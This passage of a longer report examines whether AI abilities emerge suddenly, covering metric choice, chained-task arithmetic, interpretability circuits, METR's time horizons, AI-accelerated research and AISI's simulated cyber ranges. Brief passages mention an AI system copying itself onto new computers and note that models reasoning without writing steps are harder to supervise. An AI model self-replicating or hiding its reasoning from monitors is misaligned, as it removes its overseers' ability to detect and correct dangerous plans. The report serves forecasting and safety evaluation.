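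"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities across BIG-bench appeared under one of two scores, either an exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice grade that gives a point when the model ranks the right option first. That share proves little by itself, because it depends on how many BIG-bench tasks are scored in those ways. The paper's rescoring of LaMDA is better evidence. On tasks where LaMDA's performance had jumped, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. The paper adds that some jumps would turn up by chance among so many combinations of task, score and model family. It gives the number of combinations as a million, but its round figures imply nearly 90,000.

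The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. But when the researchers counted only the photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cut-off, the count stayed near zero and then rose steeply. Networks that recognise handwritten characters showed the same pattern when they got credit only for classifying a whole set correctly.

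Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper concludes more cautiously that some of the reported jumps in ability were mirages, and it explicitly leaves open that language models may have real ones.

### Why long tasks go from failure to success

The arithmetic example is a chained task, which succeeds only if every one of its steps succeeds. If a task has k steps and each succeeds with probability p, regardless of the others, then

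chance of finishing the task = p^k

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |

Suppose a new model raises the success rate per step from 80% to 95%. A tester who scores each step sees a moderate gain, but one who looks only at finished 20-step tasks sees success rise from 1% to 36%. A model with a 70% success rate per step would finish about one attempt in 1,250, so a test with a hundred attempts would probably record no successes. The same arithmetic applies to the long tasks that AI agents work on, to cyberattacks with many stages, and to an AI system that tries to copy itself onto new computers.

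Adding steps to a task mostly delays the jump in success rather than making it more abrupt. When steps rarely fail, doubling the number of steps has almost the same effect as doubling the error rate per step. If the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, success climbs from 1% to 80% in a little over four halvings, whether the task has 20 steps or 100, though the climb starts later for the longer task. If errors halve every year, the climb takes more than four years, and if they halve every three months, it takes about one. How sudden the climb seems depends on how fast errors are falling and how often anyone tests.

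Real tasks differ from the formula in several ways. A benchmark usually mixes easy and hard tasks, which makes its average score rise more gradually. Suppose a model completes every step on half of a set of 20-step tasks and has a success rate of 0.80 per step on the other half. Its average is 0.90 per step, and it finishes 51% of the tasks, whereas a model with a rate of 0.90 on every step would finish 12%. A single hard step makes the rise more sudden because it acts as a bottleneck, as in the simulations of coupled parts. If a model's success rate is 0.99 on nineteen steps and 0.10 on the other one, it finishes 8% of its attempts. Raising the rate on the hard step alone to 0.90 lets it finish 74%.

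Models can also recover from mistakes. If a model that succeeds at 0.80 per step can notice each failure and try once more, with the same chance as before, its success rate per step rises to 0.96. Its chance of finishing 20 steps then rises from 1% to 44% without any retraining. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that many academic studies of emergence change only the model's size and keep its scaffold fixed. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in stages, and improving it might produce larger jumps. If someone outside the laboratory improved the scaffold of a model already on the market, its users could gain abilities that had never been tested for safety.

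### When only the final result matters

Measuring an ability with a smoother score doesn't make its consequences more gradual. Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, has argued that the early reports were sound because in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Many harms are also pass-or-fail. An attacker who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to steal a company's data has stolen nothing. Google DeepMind accepts that developers often care about the pass-or-fail result and may not be able to predict it from a smoother measure.

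Partial credit is still useful as a warning. Someone who had watched the success rate per step rise from 0.80 to 0.90 could have worked out roughly what would happen at 0.95. But they would need to know the steps and be able to score each one. DeepMind gives writing code as an example of a task where this is hard, because there is no obvious substitute for checking whether the program works. The computer scientist Tianshi Li also pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will improve abruptly, or when. If researchers find a smooth measure only after an abrupt improvement, it can help explain the improvement but comes too late to predict it.

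### Sudden changes inside a model

The lack of partial credit can't explain every case. Wei and colleagues had already noted that abilities also seemed to emerge on multiple-choice tasks, which have no chain of steps. Looking inside the model is a more direct way to settle the matter. Developers decide how a model learns but not what it learns, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what it has learned. They look for circuits, which are groups of connected parts that together do a particular job. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field.

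One of the best-known circuits copies patterns. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which picks out the earlier tokens that matter for the next prediction. Suppose "Maria Lopez" appears in a text and "Maria" appears again later. A previous-token head has marked "Lopez" as the word that came after "Maria". An induction head uses that mark to find "Lopez" and predict it. The induction head depends on these marks, so it can't copy the pattern until the previous-token head works.

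*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured both heads in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training). After about 1.07 billion tokens of text, the previous-token head was already forming, but the models could hardly copy at all. At the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion, repeating a sequence multiplied the probability they gave the correct token by thousands. This measure is continuous, so the jump did not come from a pass mark. However, the checkpoints are far apart relative to the training completed so far. Both came within the first 1% of the full run, but training doubled in length between them.

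In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such heads cause the change. They took the last Pythia checkpoint before an ability appeared and gave a few of its heads the attention patterns from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the ability. In a separate experiment on an artificial task, they steered a network towards the right pattern from the start, and it learned smoothly and almost at once, which shows that the delay had come from finding the pattern.

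This is good evidence that some jumps are real, but it comes from models with at most 410 million parameters and from simple skills such as continuing a repeated sequence. A complicated skill might depend on thousands of circuits that form at different times. Progress on that skill would then look smooth for the same reason that commercial solvers' gains in speed did.

#### Delayed generalisation

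In a related effect called grokking, a network memorises its training examples and then, long afterwards, suddenly becomes able to solve new ones. A standard example is addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network soon gets all its training sums right but does poorly on other sums for much longer.

According to one account, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the network first fits the example sums without much change in how it represents numbers, and later develops a more structured representation that also works for sums it has never seen. Researchers can measure the parts of the new circuit growing before the test score rises, so steady progress inside the network can precede a sudden change in what it does. Researchers don't agree on why the switch is so abrupt. Wang (2026) lists four existing ideas in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*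 and considers them all too qualitative.

Researchers usually produce grokking by training small networks on the same few examples for a very long time, whereas a large language model rarely fits all of its training text. It could still memorise certain patterns in that text, such as sums, long before it learns the general rule. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that this might link grokking to their own results.

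### Thresholds in loss

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them at several points during training on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores were no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model gives the correct token a typical probability of about 11%.

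On the exam questions, Du and colleagues still found a threshold when they measured the probability the model assigned to the right option instead of counting correct answers. The Brier score improved earlier, but they note that it can improve without the model getting better at the task. This weakens Schaeffer and colleagues' result for LaMDA, which relied on the Brier score.

Scores rose gradually past the threshold, so this was more a late start than a jump. Someone extrapolating from the weaker models would have expected no progress, but could have followed the improvement once it began. The figure of 2.2 applies only to models trained on that collection of text, because loss depends on how predictable the text is and how developers divide it into tokens.

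### Differences between training runs

Luck can also make progress look abrupt. A random seed sets a network's initial values and the order of its training examples. Developers usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell how much the seed mattered. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not.

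As the networks grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. But a graph with only one run at each size jumps wherever a run happens to land in a different cluster from the run at the previous size. On a similar counting task, one random seed produced a steep jump and another produced a nearly straight line, with the same data and settings.

Suppose the chance that a model learns a skill is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% at four successive model sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size will probably see the skill appear suddenly, at a size that depends on luck. If a hundred developers did the same and pooled their results, they would see a gradual rise in the share of models with the skill.

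Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layers 80 times, each time retraining it on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, only some runs learned to answer in multiple-choice form. The clusters remained when they measured loss on the exam questions instead of accuracy. A model three times as large learned the format every time. Baherwani and colleagues saw the same pattern in Pythia. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten training runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

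Training loss in Zhao and colleagues' runs did not split into clusters, so it could not be used to tell which runs had learned the skill. This is hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss perform equally well. They may both be right if luck matters mainly near the point where a skill first becomes learnable and Du and colleagues trained too few models to see its effect there.

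Nobody can afford to train the largest models hundreds of times to check whether the pattern holds for them. If it does, luck will matter most for skills at the edge of what they can do, which are the ones that safety testers care about. A model's failure on a test would then be weaker evidence about the next model than about the one tested, even if the developer trained both the same way.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

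Developers can forecast loss better than skills, but even forecasting loss takes care. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the usual smooth curve in models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after trying hundreds of training settings at each size. With 16 settings, the trend was too faint to estimate reliably.

Predicting a particular skill from loss is harder. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites earlier work in which compute predicted average performance on BIG-bench but not performance on individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or suddenly jumped. The trend could also be completely different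 when the set-up changed slightly, such as when there were fewer answer options.

Forecasts work better once models have started to beat chance. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error below three percentage points, but it bases its forecasts only on models that already scored at least five points above chance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) predicts accuracy after 1.4 million training steps from the first 80,000, using measures tailored to each task.

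#### Fine-tuning weaker models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, attempted the harder problem of forecasting an ability while every available model is still guessing. Their method has four steps:

1. Take checkpoints that do no better than chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune them, which means training them further, on different numbers of examples of the task.
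3. For each number of examples, find the loss at which the fine-tuned models start to beat chance. With more examples, weaker models succeed.
4. Extrapolate back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The curve they fit in the last two steps is

loss at which the ability appears = C + k × (log of the number of examples)^α

where C, k and α are constants estimated from the fine-tuned models. On exam questions and mathematical word problems, Snell and colleagues could predict the start of an ability from models trained with about a quarter of the compute it required. On tests of common sense and grammar, they needed about half. If effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year, as the estimates of Bengio and colleagues imply, this is a warning of five to eight months in the better cases and two to four in the others.

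They checked these forecasts against larger models that already existed. They also made one forecast they could not check, for a hard set of programming problems on which every LLaMA 2 model had failed almost completely. The largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion parameters, and they predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

For a dangerous capability, testers would first have to collect or write examples of the harmful work. Fine-tuning may also reveal less about tasks that combine many skills, as agents' tasks often do. The method is designed to find where an ability starts, not how quickly it will then improve. By comparison, Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 times less compute, but for skills those smaller models already had.

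#### Watching for the circuit

Another approach is to watch for the first parts of a circuit during training. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds and recorded when each one formed a previous-token head. The order in which the heads formed matched the order in which the models later learned to copy almost perfectly. The head typically formed 975 steps before copying appeared, or about 15% of the training time. Watching the loss gave the same order but only 50 steps of warning. With the forecasting rule fixed in advance, copying appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs of a wider network and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

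When Howe altered the training settings, the time between the warning and the ability changed more than twofold, but the ability consistently appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning came. A warning at step 5,000 therefore means the ability should appear at about step 5,950. In a harder trial, which used a language where previous-token heads are useful for other reasons, the simple rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs in which the network could not learn to copy. Requiring a second signal, an early improvement in copying itself, removed the false alarms.

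*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) also reports predicting the timing from a precursor, and presents this as a counterexample to Baherwani and colleagues' view that the timing is random. The two findings are compatible because nobody can tell from the training recipe when a given run will acquire the skill, but once the run is under way, researchers can predict this from its early circuits. Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities whose circuits researchers already understand, such as copying a sequence. Finding the precursors of something like planning a cyberattack would be much harder.

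## The length of tasks that AI agents can finish

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser and a command line, that works through a task in many steps without further help. Most tests of agents eventually stop measuring progress because agents score close to 100%. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of the tasks an agent can finish, which has no upper limit. Its graph has climbed so steadily that the New York Times compared it to Moore's law (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

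### From timed experts to a time horizon

In early 2026 METR's list contained 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the researchers turn them into a time horizon:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task.
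2. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is its 80% time horizon.

The curve has the formula

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

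where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and β is 0.7. The agent then succeeds 67% of the time on two-hour tasks and 33% of the time on eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is about one hour.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and agents usually finish several times faster than the experts did. The experts start without background knowledge of the particular task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee. An agent's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never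 solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

Horizons vary widely across other kinds of work. METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent operates a computer by looking at its screen. The UK AI Security Institute estimates horizons for cyberattacks in a similar way.

### From seven months to less than four

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates are faster:

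| Date of estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks and starting date. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53, moved to new testing software and re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributes the changes in its horizons mainly to the new set of tasks and to random noise. The November figure of about 110 days is no shorter than either estimate since 2024. These estimates therefore show that progress sped up at some point after 2023, but not that it kept speeding up in 2026.

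The horizons themselves have grown from minutes to days:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

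METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time of 3.6 months comes from the same report.

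If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, they would have reached 40 hours in the spring of 2028. GPT-6 Astra was available by September 2026, about 18 months ahead of that trend. The lead built up over many models, so it reflects faster progress rather than a jump, but it still surprised people who follow the subject closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave 40 hours as her 80th percentile. By March, Cotra (2026) had explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why those guesses already looked too low.

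#### Tasks that need judgment

Models do worse when no program can check the answer. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a trend yet.

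Everyday work shows a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. Naam estimates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about a year and a half of progress. Naam also finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, so everyday work may be falling further behind.

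The slower trend may be more useful to a company that wants to know when AI can replace an employee. METR's trend is often more relevant to dangerous capabilities. An attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in worked, and developers can train models on tasks with such clear results.

### Failure at a constant rate

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation of why success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. This is the continuous version of a chained task, with very many small steps. If the failure rate is λ, then

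chance of finishing a task of length t = e^(−λt)

50% horizon = ln 2 ÷ λ ≈ 0.69 ÷ λ

Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the horizon. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 per hour finishes 90% of one-hour tasks and has a horizon of about 7 hours. If its developers cut the rate to 0.05, it finishes 95% of one-hour tasks and its horizon is 14 hours. At 0.01, it finishes 99% and its horizon is 69 hours. Someone who tested only one-hour tasks would see success rise by nine percentage points while the horizon grew tenfold. At the pace METR reported in November, a tenfold increase in the horizon takes about a year.

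The formula also gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours could finish 13-hour tasks 80% of the time, but only 35-minute tasks 99% of the time. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised may care most about the 99% horizon, while a criminal who can try repeatedly may be satisfied with the 50% horizon.

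Ord's model fits METR's data reasonably well, but a single failure rate can't be right for every task. If it were, GPT-5 would have had roughly the same chance of success on every task of about two hours, instead of always solving some and never solving others. The model also doesn't explain why failure rates fall steadily. One plausible reason is that agents fail in many unrelated ways, such as misreading an instruction or forgetting an earlier result, and developers fix these one at a time. Overall reliability would then rise smoothly for the same reason that commercial solvers' speed did.

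### How far to trust the smooth curve

METR has few long tasks, which are the ones that matter most. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. In the spring of 2026 the best models could solve most of these tasks at least occasionally, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The human times in the new list are also mostly estimates, according to Faisal.

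A small jump would be hard to see in such data. The table above puts Claude Opus 4.6 at more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier. That looks like a jump of about two months ahead of the trend, but the intervals overlap so widely that the two models could be equally good or several doublings apart. METR's estimates have usually been uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction. When horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size equals 3.6 months of progress.

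The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting the experts' failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, correcting them raises the whole curve without making it steeper. The slope would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best experts. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

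Doubling the time a task takes a human may also not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard as thirty-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length, so going from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through that range in 2024 and early 2025, which may have exaggerated the speed-up that METR found in those years. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units of equal size, so the same progress can look exponential on one scale and steady on another.

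#### One exponential or several S-curves

An S-curve looks exponential at first but slows down after its inflection point, halfway up. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fit such a curve, with the inflection in June 2025. The best horizons at that time were a little under two hours, so the curve would have levelled off at less than four. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon passed that limit in the month the paper appeared, even at the low end of its confidence interval.

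The paper's second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies one S-curve for a model's basic ability by another for reasoning, which developers began to train directly in 2024:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. In the fit, the base curve inflects in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves that start at different times can look exponential until the last one levels off. The cost of solar panels fell in a similar way, with bigger factories lowering it further as gains in efficiency slowed. On this view, horizons will keep growing only while new breakthroughs arrive.

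A close fit to past data doesn't show which curve is right. The single S-curve fit best, with an average squared error of 27, against 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential, yet it failed almost immediately. Ge and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a rigorous comparison, because they fitted the curves in different ways and the curves have different numbers of adjustable constants. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their two-part model allows roughly one more doubling after June 2026 if the base is already near its ceiling, so measurements in 2027 should be a good test. METR saw no slowdown in November.

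The data also allow for faster growth. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four kinds of curve to recent models about equally well, but the curves' forecasts differ by years. In a reply on LessWrong, a critic pointed out that some of the curves would probably fit badly if they also had to match the data back to 2019.

Better evidence for smoothness is that a jump people expected in 2025 did not happen. Early that year, there were good reasons to think that much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, would push horizons to eight hours by August. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps, even though developers had also trained several models much larger than GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Have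 AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically.

### A jump in unwritten reasoning

Reasoning models normally write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers have also measured time horizons for models that must answer at once, so any reasoning has to happen inside the network. They expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-5.5 had reached about 3 minutes, but in September 2026 they estimated 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. In doublings, that gain is two to three times what they had expected for the whole period to 2028. Developers watch for dangerous plans partly by reading what a model writes, so a model that needs to write less is harder to supervise.

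The size of the jump is uncertain because GPT-6 Astra saturated much of the test, scoring at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. A curve fitted to the short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no upper limit on the interval. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that the model would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks instead gave 9 minutes. One critic replied that the model might well solve half of all tasks between two and four hours long, but agreed that any sensible horizon was probably above 8 minutes, which is still past the level forecast for 2028. The starting point is also uncertain, since the interval for GPT-5.5 runs from under a minute to about an hour.

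The scores on individual benchmarks don't depend on these assumptions. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. It rose from 28% to 92% on one set of visual puzzles and from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics, but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku. Success on these benchmarks falls so slowly as tasks get longer that raising it from 50% to 73% at a given length multiplies the horizon by about six. A moderate-looking average gain of about 20 points can therefore produce an enormous increase in the horizon.

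Some of the tests provide evidence about what changed inside the model. In one, the model must look up a fact, use the answer to look up the next, and so on. GPT-5.5 scored 63%, while GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes in chains of up to ten facts, so it can evidently carry out more steps that depend on one another before it writes anything. Adding 500 meaningless counting words to each question raised GPT-6 Astra's score on competition mathematics by another 12 points, apparently because the model can use the extra words as room for calculation. But it had already improved greatly without them, and they had little effect on most other tasks. A deeper network or a change in training could have caused the original jump, and the scores don't show which.

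Unwritten reasoning may also have been more likely to improve in a jump because it is mostly a by-product. Users can let a model write out its steps, so developers have less reason to improve its unwritten reasoning directly. In AI Impacts' terms, unwritten reasoning would be a product feature, like the altitude of a shell, rather than the product's purpose. The length of tasks a model can finish is closer to what customers pay for, and GPT-6 Astra was roughly on trend by that measure.

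### AI that speeds up AI research

People did nearly all the research behind the historical trends in technology, but that is no longer true of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

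The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main public evidence is an internal version of an Epoch index that combines many benchmarks into one score. A single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, could account for part of the rise. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) shows that the points also fit one jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz argues that a jump alone would fit the public models but not the unreleased ones. The pace has increased on either reading, but a one-time move to larger models is much weaker evidence of feedback.

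In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, the figure is two and a half. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, a threefold speed-up in algorithms takes about nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times as much, though she considers this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain.

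The effect on the curve depends on how fast AI's help grows. If it stays at its present level, harder problems and limited computing power for experiments will gradually slow progress again. If it grows just fast enough to offset them, the curve becomes steeper and then stays exponential. If it grows faster than that, each improvement speeds up the next. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating this last case leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

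Judgment is one possible bottleneck, since models design evaluations poorly. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, even infinitely fast AI can speed up research by no more than ten times. Reducing their share to a twentieth raises the limit to twenty times. The last few human tasks could therefore hold research back for a long time and then, once AI can do them, produce a large gain at once. The most tightly coupled part had a similar effect in the simulations of McNerney and colleagues.

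METR's horizons might not show for some time that growth has sped up. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be 10 times as long after a year and about 100 times as long after two. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months but each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, they will be 14 times as long after a year and nearly 1,400 times as long after two. The difference after one year is smaller than METR's usual error.

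## Cyberattack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, estimates time horizons for cyberattack much as METR does for software. Models exceeded AISI's forecasts several times in 2026, and two of them broke into its hardest simulated network the first time AISI tried them. Some of these results were well ahead of the earlier trend, but others look more sudden than they were because of how testers scored them or how much computing they allowed.

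### A time horizon with a token limit

In each of AISI's short tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. Human experts have been timed on more than a third of the tasks, and AISI relies on experts' estimates of how long the rest take. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI models' time horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every eight months (2.8-fold growth a year). In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months (nearly sixfold a year). Even if the February trend had held, a planner who relied on the November figure would have underestimated horizons by a factor of two after a year. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether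 the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

The February estimate does not depend heavily on any single model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's software tasks give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period.

It is much harder to tell how far the two new models exceeded the trend. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. To estimate a model's 80% horizon, testers need tasks long enough that the model fails more than a fifth of the time, and AISI had no such tasks for Mythos Preview.

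AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, AISI found that these models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. A fixed limit also makes old and new models easier to compare, but the results then depend on efficiency as well as ability. Suppose an older model needs 4 million tokens for a task and a newer one needs 2 million. Both could finish it, but only the newer one can do so within the limit. If many tasks need close to 2.5 million tokens, a twofold gain in efficiency can look like a jump in what models can do.

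The limit also hides what an attacker with more money could achieve. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its larger tests, forty times this limit, and thinks performance would probably keep rising beyond that. Recent models gain the most from a bigger budget, so tests under the limit probably understate their abilities more than those of older models.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model can carry out a whole attack without harming anyone. AISI's first two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to the network. The Last Ones has 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in three of its ten attempts.

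The result looks less sudden when we count completed steps. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, completed 16. *How good is Mythos?* points out that the best attempt by Opus 4.6 reached step 28, so anyone following the partial scores could have predicted a full success.

The Last Ones is a chained task, so a rough calculation can show the size of the improvement. If every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, an average of 16 steps implies a success rate of 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 implies 97.6%. The failure rate per step halved in two months, so by Toby Ord's formula the time horizon doubled. At AISI's February pace, doubling should have taken 4.7 months, so by this estimate Mythos Preview was two or three months ahead of trend.

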